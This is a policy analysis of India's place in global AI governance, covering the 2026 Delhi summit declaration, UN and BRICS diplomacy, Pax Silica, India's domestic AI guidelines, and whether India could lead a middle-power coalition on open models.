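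The 90 countries that endorsed the declaration include the United States and China, Russia and Ukraine, and Israel and Iran. Pakistan, Nigeria, South Africa and Türkiye are not among them. Four countries that use MOSIP (Ethiopia, Morocco, the Philippines and Sri Lanka) endorsed the declaration, but Togo, another user, did not. So many other countries endorsed it that it is hard to tell whether sharing the software affected support.

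The American endorsement was still an achievement for Indian diplomacy, because Washington had refused to sign the closing statement in Paris a year earlier. The Delhi text was easier to accept because it respects "national sovereignty", supports "industry-led voluntary measures" and creates no body with power over American companies.

Wider access to AI also suited American commercial plans. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* reports that the United States used the event to promote exports of complete packages of American chips, cloud services and models. One scheme would include partner countries' leading AI firms in the packages. The US Tech Corps would send people to help with deployment, and several American agencies would help finance sales.

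China had its own reasons to support the declaration. It often calls for developing countries to have wider access to AI, and Chinese companies publish most of the best open models. A government that acted on the declaration's sentence about open source would probably use more Chinese models.

Mittal attributes the broad support to the many purposes that openness can serve, such as fairness for poorer countries and national sovereignty. This explanation is persuasive, but it also shows how little the endorsers had to agree on. The declaration lets each government interpret "access" in its own way, whether as an American export package or a Chinese model it can download.

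By early December, there was little public sign that any government had changed policy or committed money because of the declaration. Indian diplomats have cited the summit at the UN, and the BRICS ministers congratulated India on hosting it. The next real opportunity is the 2027 summit in Switzerland. Mittal thinks the Swiss may encourage governments to make publicly funded code open by default and may use Apertus, their own open model, to explore whether countries can share models as infrastructure. Either step would give the Delhi sentence some practical effect.

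### India at the United Nations

India wants the UN to be the main forum for AI rules. At the Global Dialogue in Geneva on 7 July 2026, Kirti Vardhan Singh, a junior foreign minister, called the UN the appropriate place to reach consensus and described the Dialogue as "a deciding forum". According to The Tribune's *AI governance must preserve human oversight, uphold human rights, prevent misuse*, he also said that developing countries could not participate meaningfully in governance until they had closed "glaring capacity gaps".

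A few weeks earlier, India had asked for limits on the UN's scientific panel. In *Interactive dialogue by the co-chairs of the Independent International Scientific Panel*, India's ambassador to the UN, Parvathaneni (2026), urged the panel to keep strictly to its agreed mandate, avoid "policy prescription", and give AI's benefits as much attention as its risks.

Each request is reasonable, since a scientific panel may lose governments' trust if it seems to take political sides. Together, though, they would prevent the UN's scientists from recommending policies and its Dialogue from imposing them. India's position protects governments from unwanted rules, including rules on open models, but offers no way to overcome an American refusal.

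India's emphasis on capacity fits well with a coalition that shares models, data and training. However, Parvathaneni's statement praised the Delhi summit but did not mention open models. India was also not among the twenty governments that first issued the September call for control of frontier AI. A coalition that wanted to tie access to open models to independent testing would therefore have to persuade India to accept the testing.

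### China's offers at the BRICS summit

In 2025 Outlook Business' *India Signals Cautious Backing for China’s Global AI Body* reported that India was expected to support discussion of the proposed WAICO without becoming a member. When WAICO was founded in July 2026, India was the only one of the five original BRICS members that did not join, according to The Week's *The geopolitics of AI* (2026).

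India's position was awkward because it held the BRICS chair in 2026. At the New Delhi summit on 12 September, Xi Jinping invited the other members to join WAICO. The next day he proposed a BRICS community for open-source AI, with cooperation on large language models and training courses. *Xi proposes open-source AI, manufacturing push* (Raj, 2026) lists this as the first of five Chinese initiatives. Another would create an alliance to train engineers and recognise their qualifications across borders.

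In *Xi pitches open-source AI to BRICS as Beijing weighs curbs*, Stan (2026) takes the absence of Xi's ideas from the joint declaration as a sign that they failed to win over the other leaders. This is weak evidence about Xi's proposed open-source community, because the leaders issued the declaration the day before he proposed it. The BRICS leaders' 2025 statement on AI had already encouraged "open foundational models", so openness itself was not controversial.

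The harder question for India is who would lead such a community. Its members would probably build on Chinese models, and Beijing would gain prestige and contacts from organising it. India had not yet responded after the summit, according to Jagran's *BRICS को AI का ओपन सोर्स देगा चीन* (2026). Chinese analysts quoted in Deng's *China, India share objective interests in AI co-op* (2026) saw common interests in open-source AI but thought cooperation would need more political trust.

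India can get much of the benefit of open models without joining a group that shares them. Sarvam already runs Chinese models on computers in India. The government has restricted DeepSeek's online service because it stores data in China, but Mittal reports that officials privately treat the model as a technical asset and as evidence that a country can do useful work with limited computing power. Being able to download models makes India less dependent on Beijing's goodwill, and it also gives India less reason to commit to any group that shares them, including one led by middle powers.

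India could have used the BRICS chair to raise the dangers of frontier models. In *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not*, MK (2026) criticises BRICS leaders for seeking access and safety without calling for restraint on frontier development, just as the heads of several American laboratories were calling for a slower pace. The article suggests that India press for independent evaluators inside frontier companies and for capability thresholds that trigger more testing or a temporary halt. India was well placed to raise these proposals with China and Russia, though a BRICS text would not have bound the American companies. China takes over the chair in 2027, according to *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi* (朱, 2026), and will then have more influence over the agenda.

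### Pax Silica and the limits of membership

India joined Pax Silica, the US-led supply-chain group, on 20 February 2026, the day after the date on the Delhi Declaration. The New York Times' *At AI Summit, India tries to find a way* describes India as the group's tenth member and quotes the Indian foreign minister, Subrahmanyam Jaishankar, as saying that the country remained "very much wedded to strategic autonomy".

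Pax Silica membership makes sense for India, which needs American chips. It may help Indian companies find suppliers and investors, and it gives the government another way to complain to Washington. But it did not guarantee access to models. Members were not exempt from the June cut-off, and India had to ask Washington for protection against another cut-off.

From a middle-power coalition's point of view, that request was an attempt to get a private deal. It was sensible for India, which had services to protect and no coalition to rely on. But a dependable guarantee from Washington would give India less reason to spend money or political effort on a common alternative. Washington might even make the guarantee conditional on India staying out of any such alternative.

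India has also made agreements better suited to a coalition. An "AI Pact" with Germany is meant to produce joint projects in transport, energy and health care. According to *India AI Impact Summit* (Mahapatra, 2026), it should also help keep European standards compatible with India's guidelines. German companies want access to Indian developers who can build useful systems with little computing power. A few agreements like this could create common standards, such as for testing medical models, without requiring India to join a bloc.

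### The guidelines at home

India published its AI Governance Guidelines in November 2025. One of their seven principles is "innovation over restraint". The guidelines recommend relying on existing laws, such as those on data protection and consumer rights, rather than passing a separate AI law at this stage. They also encourage companies to adopt voluntary safeguards. An AI Governance Group would coordinate ministries and regulators, with technical help from experts and India's AI Safety Institute.

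In March 2024 the IT ministry tried a stricter approach, advising platforms to get permission before offering under-tested AI models to Indian users. Start-ups objected, and the ministry dropped the requirement two weeks later. It has since made binding rules on narrower subjects, including labelling synthetic images and video, but it has not placed general safety duties on frontier model developers.

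This light approach helps people who build on open models, because a small company does not need a licence to adapt one. It also reduces India's influence, because its present guidelines do not require models to pass a test before they go on sale. If middle powers agreed to require a common test, India would be the most valuable member of the group after the EU, and possibly more attractive than the EU to companies looking for new users.

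The guidelines recommend a national database of AI incidents. This could connect India to the proposals for common incident reports if companies had to contribute to the database and it used the same definitions as other countries' databases. India could take that step without giving up its general preference for voluntary rules.

### The case for Indian leadership

India's size is its main advantage. It has more than 1.4 billion people and is already one of the largest markets for ChatGPT, so its rules are harder for developers to ignore than a small market's. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* reports that Anthropic opened an office in Bengaluru and OpenAI opened one in Mumbai. OpenAI also agreed to use data centres run by Tata Consultancy Services, and Google promised an AI hub in Visakhapatnam. These companies have a lot to lose from a serious dispute with the Indian government.

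India's experience with many languages is a more distinctive strength. Its public bodies and start-ups have had to make AI work in 22 official languages and many scripts, often for people with cheap phones. Governments in Africa and South-East Asia face similar problems, so Indian advice is more relevant to them than advice from a country with one dominant language. Mahapatra writes that speakers at the summit often cited the court transcription service Adalat AI and the public translation platform BHASHINI as examples.

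India can also bring together governments that seldom cooperate. The summit attracted about 20 heads of state or government and delegations from more than 110 countries. Mittal advises India to speak mainly for the Global South, as a host that helps poorer countries get a fair share of AI's benefits, rather than present itself as a challenger to the United States and China. That role would suit India's history in the UN, but it might make a coalition less attractive to Japan or Canada, whose governments care more about security and access to frontier AI.

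Some critics question how inclusive Indian leadership would be. Mahapatra, a researcher at the German institute GIGA, found that governments and companies were much more prominent at the summit than civil society. Speakers talked about skills and opportunities but said less about protecting workers or helping people whom a faulty system had excluded. Rising electricity demand also received little attention. The declaration mentions energy efficiency and retraining but offers no remedy to people harmed by AI. Amnesty International went further and accused India of using AI in mass surveillance systems. Such criticism could weaken India's authority on rules meant to protect people from their own governments.

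India can host summits and test models with modest resources, but it lacks computing power and cannot offer partners a frontier model or enough chips to train one. A coalition with India at its centre would still get its strongest open models from China and most of its hardware from American companies.

Partners may worry most about India's hedging. Good relations with several blocs helped India gather nearly everyone in Delhi, and they protect it if one supplier becomes hostile. They also make it hard to know what India would do if membership of a coalition began to harm its relations with Washington. A coalition built on joint contracts needs members who trust one another to stay, and India has given the others little reason to believe it would.

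A coalition could avoid forcing India to choose sides by asking for limited commitments, such as sharing language tests or recognising another country's medical evaluations. A binding promise to buy only from members, or to negotiate with American laboratories as a group, would probably force that choice.

### What India has changed abroad

India's openness has had its clearest effects on other countries' public services. Governments have built identity systems with MOSIP, an Indian open-source platform, and some manufacturers have designed scanners to work with it. Namibia and Peru sought Indian help with instant payments. India offered useful technology at a low price, and other countries adopted it. These cases support the claim that openness can spread a country's technology and some of its technical standards, but they don't show that adopters will support India in negotiations over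 AI.

Open technology from abroad has also influenced India. In early 2026 India's National Statistics Office connected its data portal to AI agents through the Model Context Protocol, according to Mittal. Anthropic had created that standard and released it for anyone to use. India adopted it because it was convenient, just as other countries adopted MOSIP.

The summit may have had a small effect on frontier developers. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* describes a voluntary commitment for companies and governments to develop data sets and benchmarks in under-represented languages, using tools and methods of their choice. Developers already had a commercial reason to improve their models in Hindi or Tamil, so better scores alone would not prove that the commitment worked. Stronger evidence would be a company publishing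 results in languages with few paying customers, using tests that Indian researchers helped design.

India has had more success in changing foreign companies' behavior when it has restricted access to its market. In 2018 its central bank ordered payment companies to store Indian payment data only in India. In 2021 the bank barred Mastercard from taking on new Indian customers for failing to comply, and it lifted the ban in 2022 after Mastercard complied. India has not yet attached a comparable condition to the sale of a frontier AI model.
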